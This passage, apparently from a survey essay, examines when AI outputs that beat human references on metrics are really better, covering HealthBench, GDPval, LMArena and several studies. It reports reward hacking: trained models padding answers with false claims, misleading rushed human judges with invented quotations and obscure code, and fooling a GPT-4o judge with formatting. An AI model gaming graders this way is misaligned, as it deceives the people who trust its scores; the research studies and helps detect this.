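Plain GPT-5.4 leads by only 4.4 points. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tested their company's medical system on the same tasks and estimated a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the other scores are equally uncertain and independent, GPT-5.4's lead could be chance, but the 15-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians could not. Scores also depend on the grader. One version of the company's system, which runs on Gemini models, scored 58.5 with GPT-5 as the grader and 66.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

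### Length and coverage

Clinicians tend to write short answers. In *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same clinical questions. Median length rose from 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max, and both models' scores rose with length. As with AlpacaEval, some of that gain may reflect better answers.

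HealthBench Professional came with a length adjustment that subtracts 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. Such an adjustment can change which model ranks higher. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) used a steeper rate of 7.84 points on the hard part of the original HealthBench. Its medical model, KMed-31B, averaged about 4,100 characters per answer and scored 25.3 after the adjustment, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 1,700 characters and scored 41.2. Without the adjustment, KMed-31B would lead by about 3 points.

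Length alone probably doesn't explain why the physicians scored lower on HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.1 after the length adjustment, about 15 points above the physicians. Even if the formula also rewarded answers under 2,000 characters, the shortest possible answer would gain less than 6 points. The two scores come from different studies, but only a large difference in procedure could explain the rest of the gap.

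Length aside, HealthBench's criteria mostly reward an answer for what it contains. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify criteria by what they check. In HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 22.5% went to criteria for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than anticipating every way it could mislead.

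An answer can also score low because its writer didn't know what the grader was looking for. Mahmoud and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical questions with similar rubrics. Its medical knowledge didn't change, but it scored 0.25 when it was given only the question and 0.75 when it was also given the criteria.

A physician writing alone is closer to the first situation. OpenAI cautioned that physicians don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions. By contrast, it has long measured its models this way. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, OpenAI reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, and that it turns their feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria. A fairer comparison would give physicians examples of the rubrics and time to practice, then test them on new questions.

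### Training a model on rubrics

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way to find out how much of the resulting gain was real. One model graded the answers during training, and three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, regraded them on the same criteria without influencing the training.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the training grader had newly started to give credit. They counted a new credit as exploited if all three stronger models rejected it:

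$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

This measure is cautious because a credit counts as exploited only if all three reject it. The rate on medical questions still rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, but it stayed between 15% and 21% with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B.

The weaker grader typically gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, or treated implied claims as if they had been stated. It also accepted answers that were on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistakes far less often.

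Some of the improvement was real even with the weaker grader. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions, the model's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then slipped to 27.7 by step 450. The training grader's scores kept rising, so they did not show when to stop training. With the stronger grader, the model ended at 31.6.

A perfectly accurate grader would still inherit the rubric's gaps. To look for these, the researchers took the medical model trained with the stronger grader and had the three outside models compare its answers with those from before training. When they judged by the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When they judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a 7-point scale, show why:

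| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, at 5,778 characters compared with 2,086. They made more factual claims, and more of those claims were false. Criteria that rewarded including something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, so adding doubtful material carried little penalty.

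The size of the reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions. Under the prompt for judging without a rubric, the models had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This rule is sensible for medicine, but it favors the original model, and judges without it might have been more divided. All the judges were models, so the study doesn't show which answers physicians would have preferred.

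The disagreement was much milder on HealthBench's questions, where physicians had written the criteria and avoiding mistakes carried more weight. Excluding ties, the majority of the panel preferred the trained model in 68% of cases when it used the rubric and the original in 57% when it didn't. The overall rating fell by only 0.24. So a higher rubric score can go with a worse answer, but this experiment can't show that it did for o3 or GPT-5.4, because those models are far more capable than Qwen2.5-7B and their longer answers may contain far fewer errors.

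Two other studies look for ways to detect or reduce the problem. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant a known bias in the grader to see when a model starts to exploit it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria during training so that a model can't rely on the same ones every time.

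### Professionals comparing whole pieces of work

The main test in *GDPval* does not use lists of criteria. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and journalists, with an average of 14 years' experience. These experts turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The main results cover 220 of the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average.

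Other professionals from the same occupation then saw the request and ranked the unlabeled products. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. GPT-5 was more accurate, but Claude did better on appearance, including slide layout and document formatting. Some of Claude's wins may therefore reflect better presentation rather than better content, though a client would care about both.

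A model's combined rate of wins and ties can reach 50% while the model is still worse than the professional. If the two are equally good and 20% of comparisons are ties, the model wins 40% and its combined rate is 60%. Claude's combined rate of 47.6% means that the professional won 52.4% of comparisons outright.

Models have since passed this point. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports a 70.9% win rate for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Even if that figure includes ties, GPT-5.2 won more often than it lost unless ties made up over 42% of comparisons. In the benchmark's updated results, the best model won or tied about 74% of the time.

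The available rankings of the newest models mostly compare them with other AI models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs a version of GDPval called GDPval-AA, which Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866, just ahead of Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro. These models are very probably better than GPT-5.2, but an Elo rating against other models can't be converted into a win rate against professionals.

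### How far to trust the graders

The comparisons weren't perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. As in *CapArena*, it's hard to know which side this favored.

The human work also had an advantage, because the same expert supplied both the request and the finished work. A second professional who saw only the written request, as the models did, might have misunderstood part of it and scored lower. If so, GDPval compares models against a somewhat higher standard than an ordinary colleague's work.

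Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader from GPT-5. They scored agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their verdicts, counting a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Average agreement was 65.7% between the automated grader and people, and 70.8% between people. Two graders tossing coins to pick winners would agree 50% of the time, so the automated grader's margin above chance was about three-quarters of the margin between people.

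The automated grader did worse on strong OpenAI models, which could indicate self-preference. Both kinds of agreement were highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. An automated grader is therefore least dependable when a model is close to human level. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29% of its outputs as unfit for use, including around 3% that would have been catastrophic in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of cases, they preferred GPT-5's work, unlike the original grader. The analysis covered only GPT-5's losses, so it can't show whether professionals make catastrophic mistakes less often than GPT-5.

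Results also varied by type of work. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of the time on slide decks but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). The plain-text tasks came from different occupations, so the format may not be the cause. Models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. GPT-5 also did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their usual length and left it to work out the missing context.

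### Which claims of superiority hold up

Some medical studies avoid HealthBench's reliance on an automated grader. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a randomized trial of diagnostic reasoning in which a model working alone beat physicians by 16%. The trial's rubric covered the evidence for and against each diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself. In another trial, on complex heart cases, specialists who didn't know the source preferred cardiologists' AI-assisted assessments 46.7% of the time and cardiologists' unassisted assessments 32.7% of the time. This result supports using AI as an assistant, but it doesn't show that the AI alone would have done better than a cardiologist.

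When a task has an agreed answer, neither length nor coverage can raise the score. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians and eleven models sorted 30 patient descriptions into three levels of cardiovascular risk. Five of the models matched or beat the clinicians' pooled agreement with the correct answers. But several models made two-level errors, such as rating a high-risk patient as low-risk, which no clinician did. Individual clinicians also ranged from near-perfect agreement to very little, so a model could beat the pooled result and still fall far short of the best clinician.

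These studies and HealthBench are evidence that leading models can match or beat typical physicians at reasoning through written cases, and that the models' written answers cover more of the points physicians consider important. They don't support the claim that the models give safer advice, because rubrics miss many dangerous errors and average scores can hide rare but serious ones.

GDPval supports a broader claim because people in the same occupation judged the complete work. By the end of 2025, they more often than not preferred the best models' work to an experienced professional's on computer-based tasks with full instructions. That is strong evidence about single assignments, but GDPval doesn't test work that depends on talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or finding out what a client needs.

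## When human judges prefer the worse output

The professionals who graded GDPval's tasks spent more than an hour on each comparison. Most people who rate AI outputs spend only a few minutes, and many are crowdworkers or members of the public. Researchers often use their ratings to settle doubts about a metric's score. But hurried judges miss errors and reward qualities that a model can easily produce, such as confidence and friendliness. Even experts can misjudge work when its results aren't yet known.

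### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes people less likely to notice mistakes. They had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and used hidden instructions to vary the style. They told the models to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, to use simple language, or to use complex language.

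Crowdworkers checked 1,500 answers for seven kinds of error, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
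| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, while the researchers found errors half as often in the cautious answers. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about a tenth of the errors in the assertive answers. The complexity of the answers had little effect on how many errors the crowdworkers reported.

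The researchers' figures are rough, since they checked about 60 answers in each style and 12.5% is only six or so. They also knew what the study was testing and could probably recognize each style. But nothing in their figures suggests that the cautious answers deserved harsher treatment. The crowdworkers' haste may explain part of the gap. They were paid £0.60 per pair of answers and earned a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

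Tone also affected overall ratings. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with crowdworkers' quality ratings. Good answers may sound more confident, but telling the models to be assertive also raised their ratings slightly.

Another test suggests that raters form a general impression first and then look for errors that fit it. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different request. The crowdworkers marked these answers as less factual, even though the mismatch made them irrelevant without making their facts any less true.

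This makes it risky to let crowdworkers decide whether a human reference is accurate. In an earlier part of the study, crowdworkers found factual errors in 8.3% of the references, compared with 4.2% to 6.9% of the answers from four models. The references may really have been less accurate, or the models' answers may have sounded more confident.

### Training a model on flawed approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on rewards learned from people's judgments. If those judgments favor convincing mistakes, the training could make the model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

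In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Each task had 250 questions, and judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

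The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards, one that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. The programming reward checked only whether a program passed the two simplest tests.

| Change with training | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that judges approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
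| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy. With the specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. They used their full three minutes both before and after training, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. So they had to rely heavily on the model's argument, which sometimes included invented quotations.

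The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' tests. One of its programs passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but judges could more easily tell it was wrong because its structure was clear and it often failed their first test.

Other researchers later reviewed the code and found that, during training on the reading task, the model received only the first 482 tokens of each passage. According to GPT-4o, about 88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all, which matches the inputs Wen and colleagues list. The model could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, and could increase its reward mainly by sounding correct.

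The reviewers then repeated the general-reward version with full passages. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Full passages therefore explain most of the gain in accuracy, while the new model or prompts must explain why accuracy stopped falling even with short passages.

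The original team replied that they had made the supervision flawed on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They hadn't prompted the model to deceive or rewarded deception directly, and they said that shortening texts is common in training. This is a reasonable defense of studying a weak reward. But the reward model was a worse judge than the people it stood in for, because it couldn't look anything up in the passage, which a person can do even with only three minutes.

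This dispute doesn't affect the human results, because they don't depend on how the models came to write as they did. People with a few minutes per item approved many more wrong outputs from the trained models than from the untrained ones. But the reading task no longer supports the claim that ordinary training produces such models. The reviewers didn't recruit human judges, so they can't show whether their more accurate model was also more convincing when it was wrong.

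The programming result is better supported, though not secure. Training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the reviewers didn't rerun this task. When Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, accuracy improved and judges' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. Both sides' results suggest that the damage is greater when the reward can check less.

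### Llama 4 and the public vote

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranks chatbots by public vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and picks the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which appeared in second place on LMArena's leaderboard. The blogger Simon Willison pointed out in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the ranked model wasn't the one people could download. Meta's announcement had credited the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

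LMArena already had a way to estimate how much of a chatbot's score came from style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang had added terms for length, headings, bold text and lists to the voting model in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, much as AlpacaEval's designers did for length. They divided the difference in length by the two answers' total length, so 20 extra tokens matter much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. Length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

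The same correction moved the experimental Llama 4 from second to fifth, according to The Decoder. LMArena (now Arena) later extended it to cover emoji and emotional tone, and the model dropped under that version too. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. These corrections rely on ordinary votes rather than a controlled experiment, so they don't show whether people liked the cheerfulness itself or whether cheerful answers also tended to be more useful.

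After correction for length and formatting, the customized version of Llama 4 Maverick still ranked fifth, far above the released model's 32nd place. The customization may have improved the answers, or it may have made them more appealing in ways the correction doesn't capture. The released model wasn't weak by every standard, since Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time. The votes are good evidence that visitors preferred the customized version, but not that its answers were more accurate.

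### How much private testing helped

Meta had also tested many versions before choosing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta variants on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. Testing many variants and publishing only the best score is best-of-*n* selection with human voters as the metric, so the developer benefits from luck as well as quality.

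The amount luck adds to the top score depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. The expected maximum of 27 normal draws is about 2 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average.

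LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a smaller gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest a much larger gain, but they report about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena correctly objects that the spread of the simulated variants was arbitrary and that the difference between the two identical copies' scores was within the normal margin of error. Luck might move a model by several places, but it is very unlikely to explain a drop from second to 32nd.

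Variants can also differ in ways voters care about. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This argument holds if the voters' favorite is the best model. If voters also reward charm, choosing among 27 variants selects for charm as well as quality. New votes won't remove the resulting advantage because new voters have similar tastes.

Both sides had a stake in the argument. Many of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena agreed to label a model's score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes after release, if its developer tested more than 10 variants at once, but it didn't accept the proposal to publish every private result.

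### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Expert judges can get a comparison wrong even when no one has tried to please them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 natural language processing researchers wrote research ideas or reviewed them without knowing who had produced them. The reviewers rated ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than those from human experts, though slightly less feasible.

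The same team then had people carry out the ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from their preferred topics, giving 19 human ideas and 24 from the model. Participants spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects. These are the average ratings of the same 43 ideas, out of 10:

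| Rating | Human ideas: before → after | Model's ideas: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The model's ideas went from leading on all four ratings to trailing on all four. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, but with each idea counted once, 43 projects are too few to rule out chance as the explanation for the final human lead. Counting every review separately makes that lead statistically significant on most ratings, but several reviews of one project aren't independent evidence. The safe conclusion is that the model's lead disappeared.

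Overall ratings fell by 0.63 for the human ideas and by 1.98 for the model's. Stricter reviewing alone can't explain the difference, because it would have affected both groups. Uneven effort is a more serious possibility, since people working on human ideas spent 113 hours on average and those working on the model's ideas spent 94. But reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same score for following the original idea.

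The main difference was that first-round reviewers had to guess whether a method would work, and some explicitly assumed that the experiments would succeed. Later reviewers could read the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some of the model's appealing proposals were too expensive to run. One called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate outputs, which a first-round reviewer singled out as a possible major contribution. The person carrying it out replaced these raters with a judge model, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Six of the model's ideas had a human study replaced in this way, and none of the human ideas did. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores of the model's ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

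The first reviewers were therefore predicting how the ideas would turn out, and they predicted poorly. On most criteria, scores given before the experiments correlated only weakly with scores given afterward. For the model's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, and the model's ideas came from a 2024 system, so the result is weak evidence about the ideas of current models.

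### When to trust a human verdict

A judge needs enough expertise to recognize an error. Visitors to Chatbot Arena know best whether they liked an answer to their own question, but they may have asked because they didn't know the facts. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained annotators with an incentive to be careful. Expertise in the subject is not enough if the judge has to predict an outcome, as the first reviewers of the research ideas did.

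Judges also need enough time and access to the evidence that would show an output is wrong. For a summary or an answer about a text, that evidence is the source, and for a research idea it is the experiment's results. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people who had the same passages as the judges but no time limit. Careful readers could therefore settle those questions, though many of the judges with three minutes could not.

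Finally, researchers should set the criteria before they see the results. In Hosking and colleagues' study, people's overall ratings matched specific errors more closely when they first went through a checklist of those errors. People without the checklist rated the human references 3.62 out of 5 on average, third among five sources, while people with it rated them 3.50, last by 0.01 points. If a checklist can change the ranking, researchers who choose one after seeing the results can pick one that favors a particular source. Si and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, including that the finished projects' scores would differ, and reported that they couldn't confirm this one with their data.

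## Checks that separate better outputs from exploited evaluators

A score above the human reference can mean better output, a weak reference, a biased evaluator or an exploited one. The main cases divide as follows:

| Case | Score | Optimization pressure | Reference | Best independent evidence | Reading that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short photo captions | CIDEr | High for three of four models | Crowdworkers' captions, mostly good | Kasai and colleagues: blind graders put people first | Biased metric, some exploitation |
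| Detailed captions | Human votes | None known | Careful, but not written to the models' prompts | Cheng and colleagues: GPT-4o level with people | Output about as good |
| Generated motions | R-Precision | Moderate | Real recordings, vaguely described | Zhang and colleagues: raters preferred the recordings | Biased metric |
| Translations chosen from 128 drafts | MetricX and others | Moderate | Professional, but rated below the system | Kovacs and colleagues: no general gain from single metrics | Exploitation |
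| WMT25's top automatic entry | Five combined scores | High | Uneven across languages | Kocmi and colleagues: above the human translation in half the pairs | Varies by language |
| Reddit summaries | Reward model | Moderate | Weak | Stiennon and colleagues: labelers preferred the model | Better output, weak reference |
| Over-optimized Reddit summaries | Reward model | Very high | Weak | Stiennon and colleagues: labelers disliked them | Exploitation |
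| News summaries | Crowdworkers' ratings | None known | Poor | Zhang and colleagues: level with freelancers | Weak reference |
| Constant answer on AlpacaEval | Judge's win rate | High | GPT-4 Turbo's answers | The text answers nothing | Exploitation |
| HealthBench | Rubric score | Unclear | Physicians new to the rubrics | No blind comparison by physicians | Unsettled |
| GDPval | Professionals' choices | None known | Experienced professionals' work | The choices themselves | Better output by late 2025 |

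A score can mislead without heavy optimization. Some motion systems outscored real recordings before their developers added any reward for matching the text. The reference's origin is often a better early clue than the amount of optimization. Bullet points and TL;DRs, which people wrote for other purposes, made weak references, while the professionals' work in GDPval was hard to beat. Developers usually know both the origin and the amount of optimization before they run any of the checks below.

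### Blind comparison by qualified people

The most direct check is to show qualified people both outputs without revealing which came from a human, and ask which is better. Cheng and colleagues first asked annotators to score single captions from 1 to 5. Most captions covered the main content, so annotators struggled to choose a grade and often disagreed. Asking them to choose between two captions worked better.

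Scores can also work if the graders prepare. Kasai and colleagues wrote their rules while grading a first batch of 250 captions. On the rest, the first and second graders' agreement was 0.86 for accuracy and 0.82 for coverage, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A third grader then reviewed 100 captions and changed no scores.

Asking judges narrow questions also helps. In the news study by Zhang and colleagues, the judges barely agreed on which summary was better overall, but they agreed moderately (an alpha of 0.32) on which contained more facts. On that question they chose the freelancers' summary 51.1% of the time, which is firmer evidence of parity than the tie on overall preference.

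The number of comparisons needed depends on how small a difference matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate *p* at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

Detecting a win rate of 60% takes about 200 independent comparisons, and detecting one of 55% takes about 780. At the 142 seconds per judgment that Cheng and colleagues recorded, the first would take about 8 hours and the second about 31. Their automated test costs $4, which helps explain why developers often skip human evaluation.

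If judges prefer the human reference to the system's output, the evaluator was wrong about these outputs, but the result doesn't show whether anyone exploited it. If they prefer the system's output, it beats this reference, which may be weak. Either result can mislead if the judges are rushed, recognize a model's style or can't check the facts.

### A held-out evaluator of a different kind

A second evaluator is cheaper than a panel of judges, but it must not share the first one's errors. Before choosing one, researchers should list the first evaluator's training data, base model and inputs, then look for an evaluator that differs on all three.

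The 128-draft experiment by Kovacs and colleagues shows how much kinship matters. Compared with greedy decoding, the score on CometKiwi23-XXL changed as follows:

| Metric that chose the draft | Change in CometKiwi23-XXL |
|---|---|
| CometKiwi23-XXL itself | +8.7 |
| CometKiwi23-XL, a smaller version | +4.5 |
| XCOMET-XXL, from the same family | +4.0 |
| MetricX, a learned metric from another family | +2.2 |
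| chrF, which matches short strings of letters | +0.8 |
| Sentence-level BLEU | 0.0 |

The gain shrinks as the metrics become less alike. Human raters found no general improvement from choosing outputs with XCOMET-XXL or MetricX, so errors that the metrics share probably account for much of the gain in those rows.

A gain that also appears under a very different evaluator is better evidence of real improvement, but a lower score there doesn't prove exploitation. BLEU penalizes good paraphrases, so a translation can lose points on it while improving. The best held-out evaluators check something concrete, as the object detector did for generated images. Using several kinds of evaluator also helps. *RubiCap* reports a judge model's win rates, scores from models trained to evaluate captions, word-matching metrics and a human study, which are unlikely to share all the same errors.

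Gehrmann argues that metrics and reward models both learn spurious correlations. Someone training against a reward model could therefore use a metric as the held-out evaluator, but should first check that the two weren't trained on similar ratings.

### New human work, and an audit of the old

A fresh human baseline tests whether the stored reference was weak. The news study is a useful model because its costs are known. Zhang and colleagues assigned each of 100 articles to three freelancers. At $4 per summary, that comes to $1,200, plus 60 to 75 hours of writing. They set a word limit because limiting the number of sentences in a pilot had produced summaries of very different lengths. They also told the writers that the summaries were meant to update a newsletter's readers.

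Researchers should then have both the original evaluator and people grade the new human work. If the system's lead disappears on the original evaluator, the stored reference was weak. If people prefer the new human work but the evaluator still scores the system's output higher, the evaluator is wrong.

How model summaries compare with human ones depends on who writes the human ones. Zhang and colleagues' freelancers tied with GPT-3, but *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) cites another comparison in which people preferred language models' summaries to freelancers' up to 84% of the time. It therefore uses model-written summaries as references for ranking small models. This may rank the small models well, but a system that outscores such a reference has only outscored another model.

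Auditing the stored references takes less work than replacing them. A qualified reader compares a random sample of references with their sources and notes missing points, unsupported claims and plain errors. If a sample of 100 contains no serious errors, the share of all references with one is probably below 3%. The reader should also grade some system outputs, without being told which texts are which, because someone looking only for faults in human work will find some.

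An audit should also record what source material the human translators and the systems each received. For Czech speech at WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues had translators start from a transcript that someone had corrected against the video, while systems received the original recording and an uncorrected automatic transcript. Such a reference may be more accurate because of the corrected transcript rather than because a person translated it.

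References can be good in one respect and bad in another. The unfaithful XSum references were still fairly coherent, and ROUGE-L scores computed against them correlated at 0.71 with people's ratings of coherence. An audit that reports one overall grade would hide this difference.

### Quality at different levels of optimization

The checks so far can show that an evaluator is wrong, but not whether its error was there from the start or grew as developers optimized for the score. Researchers can distinguish the two by independently grading the quality of outputs at several levels of optimization and plotting those grades next to the evaluator's scores. A biased evaluator overrates the system from the start, whereas exploitation widens the gap between score and quality as optimization increases.

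For best-of-*n* sampling, one set of outputs is enough for the whole curve. Gao and colleagues used an estimator that works as follows. Draw *N* outputs, sort them from the lowest evaluator score to the highest, and let *qᵢ* be the independent quality of the output in position *i*. The expected quality of the best of *n* is

$$\hat{Q}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\ q_i$$

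The fraction is the chance that output *i* has the highest score in a random group of *n*. Suppose four outputs, ordered from lowest to highest score, have qualities of 3, 6, 8 and 4. The expected quality is 5.25 with one sample, 5.67 with two, 5.00 with three and 4.00 with four. Four ratings are enough to show that quality peaks at two samples, though a real study would average over many prompts.

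In reinforcement learning, researchers save versions of the model during training and grade each on the same prompts. For plotting these grades, the evaluator's score is a better horizontal axis than KL divergence because, as Gao and colleagues point out, some changes to a model raise the divergence without affecting the reward, while small, well-aimed changes can greatly alter its behavior.

A curve that is still rising doesn't show what would happen with more optimization. It can also miss a sudden change if the saved versions are far apart, and one of the experiments below includes such a jump.

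### Changing the style or the content

An evaluator that measures quality should give the same score when only the style changes and a lower score when someone adds a serious error. Earlier tests added wrong doses to medical answers, and the rubrics often missed them. A test that changed only the style came about by accident.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs that combined four base models with four mixtures of rewards. In one mixture, GPT-4o compared the models' answers to HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with the correct answers, and gave 1 point to each answer it marked correct and 0 to any other. GPT-4o also judged the models' answers in a test on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training.

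In one run, Qwen3-4B, a small open model trained only on HotpotQA, scored about 5% on SimpleQA for around 400 steps and then rose sharply to about 95%. On a fixed set of 150 questions at the end of training, it scored 31.3%, a difference that Su doesn't explain. But only 6.7% of the answers contained the correct answer or its main words, down from 8.0% before training.

The judge's mistakes were systematic. In five gradings of the same answers, the score stayed between 32% and 34%. The model had started writing longer answers with headings, bullet points and bold text. On HotpotQA, 55% of its answers included an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13% in any other run.

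Su then had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to the models' answers without changing what they said, and the same judge graded them again. A second test used another model, which Su labels "GPT-5 (o3)", to restyle them. These are the shares marked correct:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Questions | Original | Restyled by GPT-4o | Restyled by second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
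| Trained on math only | SimpleQA | 3.3% | 14.7% | – |
| Trained on mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Trained on mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

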